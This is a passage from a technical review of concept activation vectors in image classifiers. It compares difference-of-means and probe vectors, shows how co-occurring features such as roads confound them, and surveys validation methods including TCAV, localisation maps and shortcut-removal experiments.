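Suppose half of the images contain a car, and a road appears in 80% of the car images and 20% of the others. A car adds (1, 0) to the activation and a road adds (0, 1), whether or not the other is present. The average activation is then (1, 0.8) for the car images and (0, 0.2) for the others. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the reference direction for "car", (1, 0). More photographs of the same kind would only make the estimate of (1, 0.6) more precise.

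A probe trained on the same images also uses the road, but less. Within each group, the presence or absence of a road gives the second neuron a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If both neurons also have noise with a variance of 0.16, the variances within each group are 0.16 and 0.32, and the neurons are uncorrelated. The best linear probe, in the least-squares sense, divides each entry of the mean difference by the matching variance:

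w = (1 / 0.16, 0.6 / 0.32) = (6.25, 1.875)

This is the direction (1, 0.3), which is 17 degrees off. A road is evidence for a car, but weaker evidence than the first neuron, so the probe gives it less weight. How much less depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, the probe would point along (1, 0.04), because the first neuron alone would be almost enough to tell whether there is a car. With a noise variance of 1, it would point along (1, 0.52), nearly the same direction as the average.

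The average was exact in the stripes example, but the probe comes closer in the car example. Which method represents a concept more accurately depends on whether the distractors in the images are correlated with it. Pahde and colleagues found the difference of means closer to the reference direction in their controlled tests, but photographs in which distractors co-occur more strongly with the concept could reverse that result.

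Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate correlated sources. They don't count this as a misinterpretation, since the correlated activity does accompany the condition. That is reasonable if the goal is to find cars in similar photographs, but deleting cars from an activation while keeping the roads requires a vector with no road component.

### Regressing on several labels at once

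If the images also have labels for "road", a regression can separate the effect of a car from the effect of a road. The previous section showed that predicting each neuron's activation from a single label gives the difference of means. Predicting it from both labels gives the effect of a car with the presence of a road held fixed. Among images with a road, the average activations are (1, 1) with a car and (0, 1) without one. Among images without a road, they are (1, 0) with a car and (0, 0) without one. The difference is (1, 0) in both groups, so the regression also gives (1, 0) for a car.

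The regression reaches this answer through the correlation between the labels, which is 0.6. The difference of means for "road" is (0.6, 1), because roads bring cars with them just as cars bring roads. Subtracting the road's share gives

(1, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0.6, 1) = (0.64, 0)

and dividing by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 gives (1, 0).

This works only if the effects add up and somebody has labelled the confounding concept. It also requires some images of cars without roads and some of roads without cars. If every car image had a road and no other image did, the two labels would be identical, and no calculation could separate their effects.

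### Making the vectors perpendicular

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) started by computing difference-of-means vectors for the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", had vectors pointing in similar directions, and attributes that seldom occur together had vectors pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then adjusted all 40 vectors together, adding a penalty to the original loss for nonzero cosine similarities between vectors, with its strength set by a number α.

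In VGG16 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular within 300 rounds of adjustment, and the average AUC fell only slightly. The change in AUC varied by concept, and in VGG16 it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". When the vectors were trained from scratch with α between 0.0001 and 1, they became perpendicular and their average AUC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At much larger values of α, the AUC dropped sharply, since a random set of perpendicular vectors incurs as little penalty as a useful one.

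Erogullari and colleagues tested the adjusted vectors by using them to add and remove concepts. They used an image generator trained on CelebA that turns a face into a list of numbers and back into a picture. When they moved a face along the original vector for "wearing necktie", it gained a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. The adjusted vector added the tie with much less effect on the rest of the image. The paper shows these results as examples and doesn't report how often each vector succeeded.

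In the more controlled removal test, the researchers stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network could use the date as a shortcut to "blond". They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and 10% of the unstamped ones, so that the box and the date tended to occur together. Removing the original date vector from the network's activations raised accuracy slightly on photographs that all carried a date, but lowered it considerably on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the network did well on both.

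Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't always correct them, however. It works in the car example, where the difference-of-means vectors (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) are 28 degrees apart and turning each outwards by 31 degrees gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). But suppose the network represents a car as (1, 0) and a road as (0.6, 0.8), and the two occur independently. The difference-of-means vectors would then be correct at 53 degrees apart, and making them perpendicular would turn each one 18 degrees away from its reference direction. Two vectors can be similar because the concepts co-occur in the labelled images or because the network's representations of them overlap, and the angle between the vectors doesn't show which. Both may well be true of "beard" and "moustache".

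### ConceptBasis

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) combine the two remedies. They control for co-occurrence with a joint regression and train small networks on the output of a frozen text-aligned model to bring the remaining effects closer to perpendicular.

Zhou and Gerych used THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and split it by object class into 1,298 classes for training, 278 for development and 278 for testing, so no test class appeared in training. A joint regression needs a label for every concept on every image, so they had a multimodal language model, Gemma 4, produce the labels. Gemma first suggested one- or two-word properties for each of the 18,211 training images, which gave 1,349 different phrases. Zhou and Gerych dropped rare phrases, merged those that applied to the same classes, such as "fuzzy" and "furry", and kept the 256 most common properties.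 Gemma then judged all 256 for every image. This second pass mattered because the initial suggestions left out most of the properties that were true of an image. Gemma had suggested an average of 8.2 properties per training image, but identified 22.5 when it judged the full list.

The images went through the frozen image encoder of SigLIP 2, which gives 1,536 numbers per image. A small trainable network, called an adapter, reduced these to 256, and a second adapter did the same for captions. With **Y** as the table of labels and **Z** the table of adapted image vectors, both centred, the concept vectors are the rows of

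B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

The matrix YᵀY/n records which concepts occur together, and inverting it removes their shared contribution. The small penalty α, set to 0.01, keeps rare or strongly correlated labels from producing erratic vectors. This ridge regression predicts activations from labels, whereas a ridge probe predicts a label from activations.

All the adapters learned to match images with their captions. Some had an additional goal, which for ConceptBasis was to make the rows of **B** perpendicular. Zhou and Gerych measured the remaining overlap as the root mean square of the cosine similarities between pairs of concept vectors. They also tested whether concepts can be added together. They took ten properties of a test image, summed the image scores along those ten vectors, and checked whether the right image was among the top five of 278. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time.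 The results are averages over five training runs:

| Additional training goal | Concept vectors | Overlap | Right image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Difference of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| None | Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| None | Joint regression, then made exactly perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Perpendicular differences of means | Difference of means | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Perpendicular differences of means | Joint regression | 0.109 | 51.8% |
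| Perpendicular joint-regression vectors (ConceptBasis) | Joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| The retrieval task itself | Joint regression | 0.104 | 82.2% |

Switching from averages to joint regression removed about a third of the overlap without additional training, so co-occurrence in the images accounts for at least that much of it. But the switch hardly improved retrieval. Making the vectors exactly perpendicular afterwards achieved about half of ConceptBasis's gain, and the rest required changing the image vectors. When Zhou and Gerych trained for perpendicular averages and then measured the effects by joint regression, retrieval fell to 51.8%. This would be expected if the training had arranged the adapted space around vectors that still included co-occurring concepts. The ConceptBasis vectors overlap no more than random directions in 256 dimensions, which have an overlap of about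 0.063.

Matching of images and captions was unaffected. The right match was in the top five 96.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for adapters trained only on captions. Detection got worse, with an average AUC of 0.868 for ConceptBasis and 0.907 for the difference of means. This was measured on 174 of the concepts, chosen because they also occur in the vocabulary of SpLiCE, a method that describes images with word vectors. Zhou and Gerych expected the difference of means to do better, because co-occurring concepts are useful clues. The two AUCs also come from different adapters, so the regression may not explain the whole drop.

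Zhou and Gerych list two limits. The labels come from a language model and may contain its errors, and the regression controls only for the 256 concepts on the list. The second limit is serious because Gemma was instructed to judge only the named object and to ignore the background, other objects and the lighting. A road behind a car would have no label, so the regression couldn't control for it. Retrieval doesn't directly test faithfulness, since it doesn't compare a vector with the change that adding one concept produces. The vectors also belong to the adapted space, so they don't describe how SigLIP 2 itself represents the concepts.

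### When the two vectors agree

A probe computed with Fisher's formula points in the same direction as the difference of means when the neurons vary equally and independently, so that the activations in each group form a round cloud. For a single concept, it is enough for the difference of means to lie along one of the cloud's principal axes, so that no distractor runs diagonally to it. Neurons in real layers are correlated, and Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated measurements very unlikely in brain data too.

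The probe and the average can agree and still both be wrong. If the car images had a lot of equal noise on both neurons, their clouds would be nearly round, and both vectors would point along (1, 0.6), which includes the road as well as the car.

The vectors should agree in some cases, such as at the last layer of a classifier that has trained for a long time. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how such networks tend towards a regular arrangement called *neural collapse*. The activations of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average. Measured from the global average, these class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The network's weights for a class come to point in the direction from the global average to the class average, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest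 class average.

For a class such as "zebra", the weights in the last layer are a probe vector that the network learned during its own training. Under neural collapse, they point in the direction of the zebra average minus the global average. That difference is the FastCAV vector, which has the same direction as the difference of means. Training an SVM to separate zebras from everything else would also give this direction. The other class averages are all equally far from the zebra average, so the widest gap between zebras and the other classes runs from the zebra average towards the middle of the others.

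The conditions for neural collapse are strict. It typically appears after the error on the training images has fallen to nearly zero, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) notes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) adds that the classes should have equal numbers of images and noise-free labels. Neural collapse also concerns only the classes that the network learned to predict. "Striped" is not one of them, and its positive examples would form separate clusters for zebras, tigers and so on, each with its own average. DINOv2 and CLIP train without class labels, so they have no such classes.

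## How can one tell whether a vector captures the intended concept?

Any two sets of images yield a vector, so a vector computed from images of cars may not represent cars. It might represent roads, which often appear in the same images. Several checks can show how well a vector matches the intended concept, but a road vector would pass some of them more easily than others.

### Accuracy on new images

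The usual check is to use the vector to classify labelled images that were not used to compute it. Low accuracy means that the layer doesn't represent the concept, that it doesn't represent it along a single direction, or that more training images are needed to find the direction. High accuracy doesn't show whether the vector responds to the concept itself, its usual surroundings or both.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far a probe can get without any examples of the concept. They used 148 kinds of object from Broden, each present in at least 150 images and covering at least 1% of the picture, and took activations from the last stage of ResNet-50. For "horse", the procedure was:

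1. Train a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for images with horses.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 mistakes as positive examples and the original 50 horseless images as negative examples.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe never receives a picture of a horse. Across the 148 concepts, these false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

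Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% without learning from the object. But the similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure itself produces some of it. The mistakes are images that score high along the first vector, so a probe trained to recognise them will tend to recover that vector, whatever it represents. Even a perfect "horse" vector would make some mistakes because of noise, and training on those would lead back towards the same vector. Researchers have to look at what the two vectors respond to in order to find out what they share.

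Judging vectors by a classifier built on them is no more reliable. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model scores an image along a list of concept vectors and predicts its class from those scores alone. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that an equal number of random directions works about as well as the concept vectors. Scores along enough random directions preserve most of the information in an activation, so the classifier can succeed even if none of the scores measures the concept it is named after. The paper therefore also measures the cosine similarity between each vector and one trained on the full dataset with correct concept labels. This test is stricter, but the reference vector can also include features that accompany the concept in that dataset.

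### Inspecting what the vector responds to

The simplest check is to sort new images by their cosine similarity to the vector, as in the pinstripe example. For "car", the images closest to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probe vector were whole scenes, with roads, buildings and vegetation around the cars. The images closest to a vector trained on the outlines of cars showed shiny car parts. Sorting can reveal a serious error, such as when none of the top images contain cars, but top images of cars on roads would fit "car", "road" and "traffic" equally well. The highest-ranked images are also unusual by definition, so Fong and Vedaldi recommended looking at images from several parts of the ranking.

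*Activation maximisation* creates an image instead of choosing one. It starts with random pixels and changes them step by step so that the activation points more and more in the vector's direction. Random rotations, scalings and crops between steps discourage fine patterns that affect the network but mean nothing to a person. Kim and colleagues used it to check vectors for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies, and recognised the concepts in the results. Images generated from the probe vectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed boats with water, cars with roads and horses with grass or hay. Images from the outline-trained vectors contained less background.

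The researchers also used this technique to examine the false-positive vectors. They subtracted from the "car" probe vector its projection onto the matching false-positive vector:

v_car − (v_fp · v_car) v_fp

Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in the images synthesised from the result. This supports their conclusion better than the cosine similarity does, because it shows what the shared part contained. But people have to interpret the images, which can be difficult. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite earlier findings that synthetic images explain little more than natural ones and that convolutional networks process the two differently.

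A *localisation map* shows which parts of a photograph produce the score. In a layer with H × W positions, the contribution of position (h, w) is

φ(h, w) = b/(HW) + Σ_c v(c, h, w) × a(c, h, w)

where the sum runs over the channels and b is the probe's bias. Adding up the contributions from all positions gives the probe's score, v·a + b, so the map accounts for the whole score. The maps for the "car" probe highlighted the lower parts of cars, including the wheels and the road. For the outline-trained vector, the contributions were spread more evenly over the car. Localisation maps also revealed the "building" probe's reliance on the upper corners, which is hard to notice with the other visualisations.

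Maps are useful only for concepts that occupy a particular place in the picture. They are also less precise than they look, because each position in a late layer depends on a much larger area of the picture than the square it represents on the map. For example, a patch of road may be highlighted partly because of the car above it.

### Measuring alignment on masked and altered images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also proposed three numerical measures. *Hard accuracy* is classification accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should score poorly on this measure.

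The *segmentation score* measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. It uses a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, and keeps only the positive contributions φ⁺ from the localisation map:

segmentation score = average over images of Σ m(h, w) φ⁺(h, w) / Σ φ⁺(h, w)

*Augmentation robustness* measures how little the score changes when an alteration leaves the concept in place. The researchers flipped images horizontally, removed the colour, added noise or replaced the background. If an alteration changes the activation by Δ, then

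robustness = 1 − average of |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖

For the "striped" vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a change of (0, 4, 3), the projection is 2.4 and the change has length 5, so the robustness is 1 − 2.4/5 = 0.52. The robustness would be 1 if the change were perpendicular to the vector.

They applied these measures to probe vectors, differences of means and segmentation-trained vectors. To compute a segmentation-trained vector, they adjusted the weights until the map of contributions matched the object's outline as closely as possible. All the vectors came from 50 positive and 50 negative images, and the results are averages over five repetitions:

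| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Probe, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

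With new backgrounds, even the best vector was right only 61% of the time, so none reliably recognises objects outside their usual surroundings. The segmentation-trained vectors were the worst at ordinary classification but the best on the other three measures, where the difference of means came last. Its advantage in the controlled tests of Pahde and colleagues didn't carry over to these photographs, in which other things tend to appear with the object.

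Averaging the probe vector and the segmentation-trained vector gave a good compromise. With pooling, the combined vector matched the probe's accuracy of 84.8% while raising hard accuracy to 58.6% and the segmentation score to 0.205.

The absolute values need careful interpretation. An object pasted onto a random background makes an unusual image, which could shift all the scores past a threshold chosen for normal photographs. Accuracy at that threshold would then fall even if the vector still ranked images correctly, so an AUC on the same images would be useful too. A segmentation score of 0.16 may be good or bad depending on the size of the objects, since a map spread evenly over the image scores exactly the object's share of the area.

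Robustness has a similar problem. This layer has 100,352 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997 for robustness. That is higher than any concept vector's robustness to a new background, so high robustness is meaningful only if the vector also detects the concept.

The ranking also depends on the number of training images, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied from 10 to 250 of each kind. The probes and segmentation-trained vectors kept improving with more images. The difference of means was accurate with small sets but didn't improve with larger ones. Instead, it became less robust, and its vectors for different concepts became more similar.

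Their explanation is that a rare exception barely changes an average but can move a classifier's boundary, as when 99 of 100 horse images show grass and one shows a beach. They therefore recommend the difference of means when images are scarce, a probe when images are plentiful, and segmentation training for objects with available masks.

These results cover only objects and one layer of one convolutional network. *ConEx* suggests that difference-of-means vectors may be harder to validate in vision transformers. It proposes measures of a vector's purity and its relevance to the prediction, and transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. *ConEx* attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of working with patch-level representations.

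### Measuring the effect on the model's output

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the concept. Kim and colleagues designed their zebra test, called *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), for that purpose. Let h(**a**) be the network's score for "zebra" when the chosen layer has activation **a**, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The sensitivity to the unit vector **v** is the directional derivative

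S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(**a**) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each neuron's activation rises. If the gradient is (1, −1, 0.5) for one photograph and **v** is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The *TCAV score* is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives a score of 0.8. A TCAV score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect on the class score, and a TCAV score near 0 suggests that the concept tends to lower it.

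A vector computed from two random sets of images also gives a TCAV score, so a concept vector's score could be due to chance. To test this, Kim and colleagues recompute the concept vector with new random negatives, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of 30 concept vectors with those of vectors computed from two random sets. It uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and requires p < 0.01. This comparison is safer because it doesn't assume that meaningless vectors score exactly 0.5 on average.

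A significant result shows that the effect persists across sets of negatives. But every rerun uses the same positive examples, so the test can't detect whether a "striped" vector also encodes grass.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word was always the correct class for one network, and random to varying degrees for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The resulting accuracy indicated that the networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, but in some cases relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this pattern. Fifty people also judged whether the image or the caption mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. They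 were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The effect should also be specific to the right classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. A step along the vector raised the scores of the dog classes about 70% of the time, and those of most other classes near 50% of the time. The probe, the difference of means and the segmentation-trained vector all showed this pattern. So a vector with poor hard accuracy can still affect the expected classes, and passing this test doesn't mean the vector is free of background.

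The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so 100 tiny increases count the same as 100 large ones. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based explanations, also uses a magnitude version that averages S over the images. Neither version is useful after the network's last nonlinear step, because the gradient there is the same for every image. S is then also the same for every image, and the TCAV score of a single vector can only be 0 or 1, as Nicolson and colleagues point out.

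Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the TCAV score often still varied between runs even with enough random images to make the vector itself stable. They attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. If a concept has no effect on a photograph's zebra score, S differs from zero only because of sampling error, so its sign is random however small the error is. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

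Schnoor and colleagues argue against dividing the images, because each run then has a noisier vector. Their α-TCAV uses all the images for one vector and replaces each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S / τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of S due to the choice of images behind the vector, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With S = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, a photograph contributes 0.69 instead of 1. This is the probability that the true effect is positive, if positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand. Another setting of the method reproduces the expected score of the divided runs with roughly a third less variance. These results assume that the sampling error is Gaussian. On that assumption, α-TCAV is the better use of a fixed set of images, while averaging several runs is easier with existing software. Neither method corrects a vector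 that points at the wrong thing.

### Changing only the negative examples

In the car and road example, where a car adds (1, 0) and a road adds (0, 1), the car images have an average activation of (1, 0.8). The difference of means then depends on which negatives a researcher chooses:

| Negative examples | Their average | Difference of means | Angle from the reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
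| Indoor scenes without roads | (0, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 39° |
| Street scenes, 80% with a road | (0, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Empty roads only | (0, 1) | (1, −0.2) | 11°, away from "road" |

All three vectors would be labeled "car", but for a class that depends on roads, the first would give a positive sensitivity and the third a negative one, even if cars themselves had no effect. Repeating the test with new random samples of indoor scenes wouldn't reveal the problem, because each sample would have the same bias. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negatives could substantially change a vector's meaning in a model that diagnoses melanoma.

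Schnoor and colleagues examined the worst case with an attack on TCAV. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of three classes, the attacker chooses whether the sensitivities should be positive or negative. An optimiser then adjusts the concept vector so that as many images as possible have the chosen sign, which drives the TCAV scores towards 1 or 0. Counting signs gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so the attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation.

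The researchers use the attack to illustrate how strongly a vector can depend on the "rather arbitrary" non-concept data. But the attack works on activations, so it doesn't show that a plausible collection of photographs could produce the same result. It does mean that a TCAV score is hard to interpret without knowing which negatives were used.

### Layers, entanglement and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied three other ways a vector can be misleading. They created Elements, a set of synthetic images that each contain four objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so they know which concepts should matter for each class.

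Vectors in two layers are called *consistent* if adding either one has the same effect on the rest of the network for every image. Vectors generally can't be consistent when a nonlinear step lies between the layers. Suppose the step sets negative values to zero, and the earlier vector adds 2 to a neuron. If the neuron's value is 1 for one image and −1 for another, its output rises by 2 for the first image (from 1 to 3) but only by 1 for the second (from 0 to 1). A vector in the later layer adds the same amount for every image, so it can't match both changes.

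Tests that use vectors with the same name can therefore measure different things. In Elements, probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in each layer tested. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV scores indicated that "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In a ResNet-50, probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in all the layers tested. Results from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while results from earlier layers suggested no effect. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found several late layers in which the "dog" vector had no marked effect on dog classes, although accuracy generally rises with depth. So the layer with the most accurate probe isn't always the best choice.

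*Entanglement* means that a vector for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors' cosine similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, the two vectors were nearly as similar as vectors computed repeatedly for the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green".

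In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour was irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The high score more likely came from the overlap between the two vectors. The significance test confirms that the vector has a real effect, but "red" is the wrong label for that effect.

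A vector can also represent a concept in only one part of the image. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights of a flattened vector by position and compute the length of the channel weights at each one:

n(h, w) = √(Σ_c v(c, h, w)²)

These *spatial norms* were roughly uniform when the striped objects could appear anywhere in the image. When all the positive examples had stripes on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero elsewhere.

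Concept vectors that depend on location can be useful when made deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes or triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while scores for those on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. This shows that the network's response to these concepts depends on where they appear. A researcher whose examples happened to be off-centre would get the same kind of vector without knowing it.

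### A validation procedure for one concept

For "car", a validation could proceed as follows:

1. List what usually accompanies cars, such as roads, buildings and daylight. Choose negatives that contain these things as often as the positives do, and record where the images came from.
2. Set aside ordinary test images and a separate hard set with cars in unusual places and roads without cars.
3. Compute a probe vector and a difference of means in several layers, each with at least 30 random samples of negatives. Check that repeated vectors have high cosine similarity. If they don't, add more images or pool over positions.
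4. Measure accuracy and AUC on the ordinary test images. Nicolson and colleagues used only vectors with at least 90% accuracy, which is a reasonable threshold for further testing.
5. Repeat the measurement on the hard set. If empty roads score higher than cars indoors, return to step 1 and change the training images.
6. View images from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, along with their localisation maps. If masks are available, compare the segmentation score with the average share of the picture that cars occupy.
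7. Compute vectors for "road", "building" and "lorry" from similar images. A high similarity between "car" and "road" suggests entanglement, while some similarity between "car" and "lorry" is to be expected. For flattened vectors, also plot the spatial norms.
8. Compute TCAV scores in every layer that passed, for classes that should depend on cars and for classes that shouldn't. Compare them with the scores of at least 30 vectors made from random image sets, and with those of the "road" vector.
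9. If it is possible to add a car to an image without changing anything else, compare the vector with the resulting change in activation. This is the most direct test of its direction.
10. Name the vector after what it passed. If it still responds to empty roads, call it "car or road" and report the layer and the negatives with every result.

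## Which vector works better for detecting, measuring and removing a concept?

Probes were better at detecting a concept in both sets of experiments, but the results conflict on which vector is better for measuring or removing one. When researchers added a concept to images, the difference of means matched the concept's effect better than any probe vector and worked better for training a network not to rely on a shortcut. In a larger benchmark of mostly ordinary photographs, removing the difference of means did far more harm than removing a probe vector.

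### Adding the concept by hand

Pahde and colleagues stamped a time and date on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs. In a set of 12,611 X-rays for estimating children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. They also generated pictures of birds with FunnyBirds, a tool for making synthetic test images. Each of the ten bird classes has one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts are random.

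This gave them the same image with and without the concept. Each pair has its own reference direction,

hᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)

where xᵢ⁺ contains the concept and xᵢ⁻ doesn't. For the birds, they swapped the defining part for a random one and left the rest alone. The score of a concept vector is its average cosine similarity to these reference directions.

In VGG16, the difference of means scored higher than the SVM vector in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, while the SVM vector had the higher AUC. The trend was the same in other convolutional networks. Rescaling the neurons before training brought the probe vectors closer to the reference directions, but the difference of means still scored higher.

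The difference of means was also less sensitive to labelling errors. When the researchers labelled some unstamped photographs as stamped, the probes' similarity to the reference directions fell rapidly, while that of the difference of means stayed high. We should expect this if the errors are random. If a share q of the positive examples actually lacks the concept, their average becomes (1 − q)μ⁺ + qμ⁻, and the difference of means becomes (1 − q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is shorter but has the same direction.

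### Does the reference direction favour averages?

To some extent it does, because the average of the paired differences is itself a difference of means:

(1/n) Σ (a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where both averages are over the paired images. The scoring rule has the same built-in preference. If uᵢ is hᵢ divided by its length, the score of a unit vector v is the dot product of v and the average of the uᵢ. The highest possible score therefore belongs to the vector that points along this average, and no classifier can beat it.

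But a difference of means can still score badly, because researchers usually compute it from different images with and without the concept, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If they instead add the concept to randomly chosen images, the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The difference between their averages then estimates the concept's average effect, as in a randomised drug trial.

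Even the timestamps are random only among melanomas. Comparing stamped melanomas with unstamped ones would isolate the timestamp, but using photographs of every diagnosis as the comparison group would add features of melanoma to the vector.

So the alignment results mostly confirm what random insertion should produce. The reference direction is still a sensible standard for measurement, because sensitivity is how the network responds when the concept is added. Tests of the network's output are stronger evidence, since they don't assume that the best vector is an average.

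### Measuring what a network uses

Pahde and colleagues first measured a classifier's sensitivity to a concept in a case where the correct value is zero. The linear classifier separates two classes with the weights (1, −1), and the concept shifts activations by (1, 1). The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so adding the concept doesn't affect the classification. The sensitivity computed from the difference of means stayed at zero, while the sensitivity computed from an SVM vector depended on the angle of an unrelated distractor.

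In the bird pictures, by contrast, the defining part is the only useful clue to a bird's class, so a network that classifies the birds correctly must use it. TCAV scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers report how far each score is from 0.5, so the best possible result is a distance of 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, the difference of means reached that distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. The vectors from the lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and the SVM all understated the networks' reliance on the part, even though most of these probes detected it in new images with more than 90% accuracy.

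This measure is lenient because it counts a TCAV score of 0 as much as a score of 1. A vector that wrongly indicated that the defining part lowered the class score in every image would get the highest possible rating. Maps of sensitivity at each image position are a useful supplement. For some wings in VGG16, the SVM vector had positive sensitivity on the wing, but negative values elsewhere outweighed it. The difference of means had its positive sensitivity on the wing.

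In ResNet-18, all the vectors reached 0.5. Even for the probes, the sensitivity was positive across the whole 7 × 7 grid of the last convolutional layer, so noise at irrelevant positions couldn't reverse the sign of the total. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly. The difference of means therefore measures concepts better only in some networks, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which ones.

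### Training a network out of a shortcut

To test removal, Pahde and colleagues used networks that had learned the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut to a class. They trained each network further with RR-ClArC, a method that adds a penalty of S², where S is the sensitivity to the concept vector from the previous section. The network then learns to make its output depend less on that direction. If the vector is accurate, a network that has unlearned the shortcut should do well even when every test image contains the artefact. The table gives the accuracy on such images, in per cent:

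| Network and shortcut | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28 | 36 | 37 | 69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 50 | 70 | 63 | 75 |
| ResNet-50, timestamp | 51 | 68 | 69 | 71 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 48 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 65 | 67 | 72 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 67 | 61 | 72 | 73 |
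| Vision transformer, brightness | 38 | 48 | 62 | 61 |

The difference of means was best or tied for best in seven of the eight rows, and its lead was statistically significant in four. The size of the lead varied a lot. The timestamp in VGG16 was the only case in which the probes mostly failed and the difference of means mostly succeeded. In the vision transformer, logistic regression did about as well as the difference of means.

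The researchers also measured *artefact relevance*, the share of the evidence for a prediction that comes from the artefact's region of the image. For the timestamp in VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 55% with the SVM vector. The gap between the two vectors was smaller in ResNet-50 (37% and 40%) and EfficientNet-B0 (48% and 52%).

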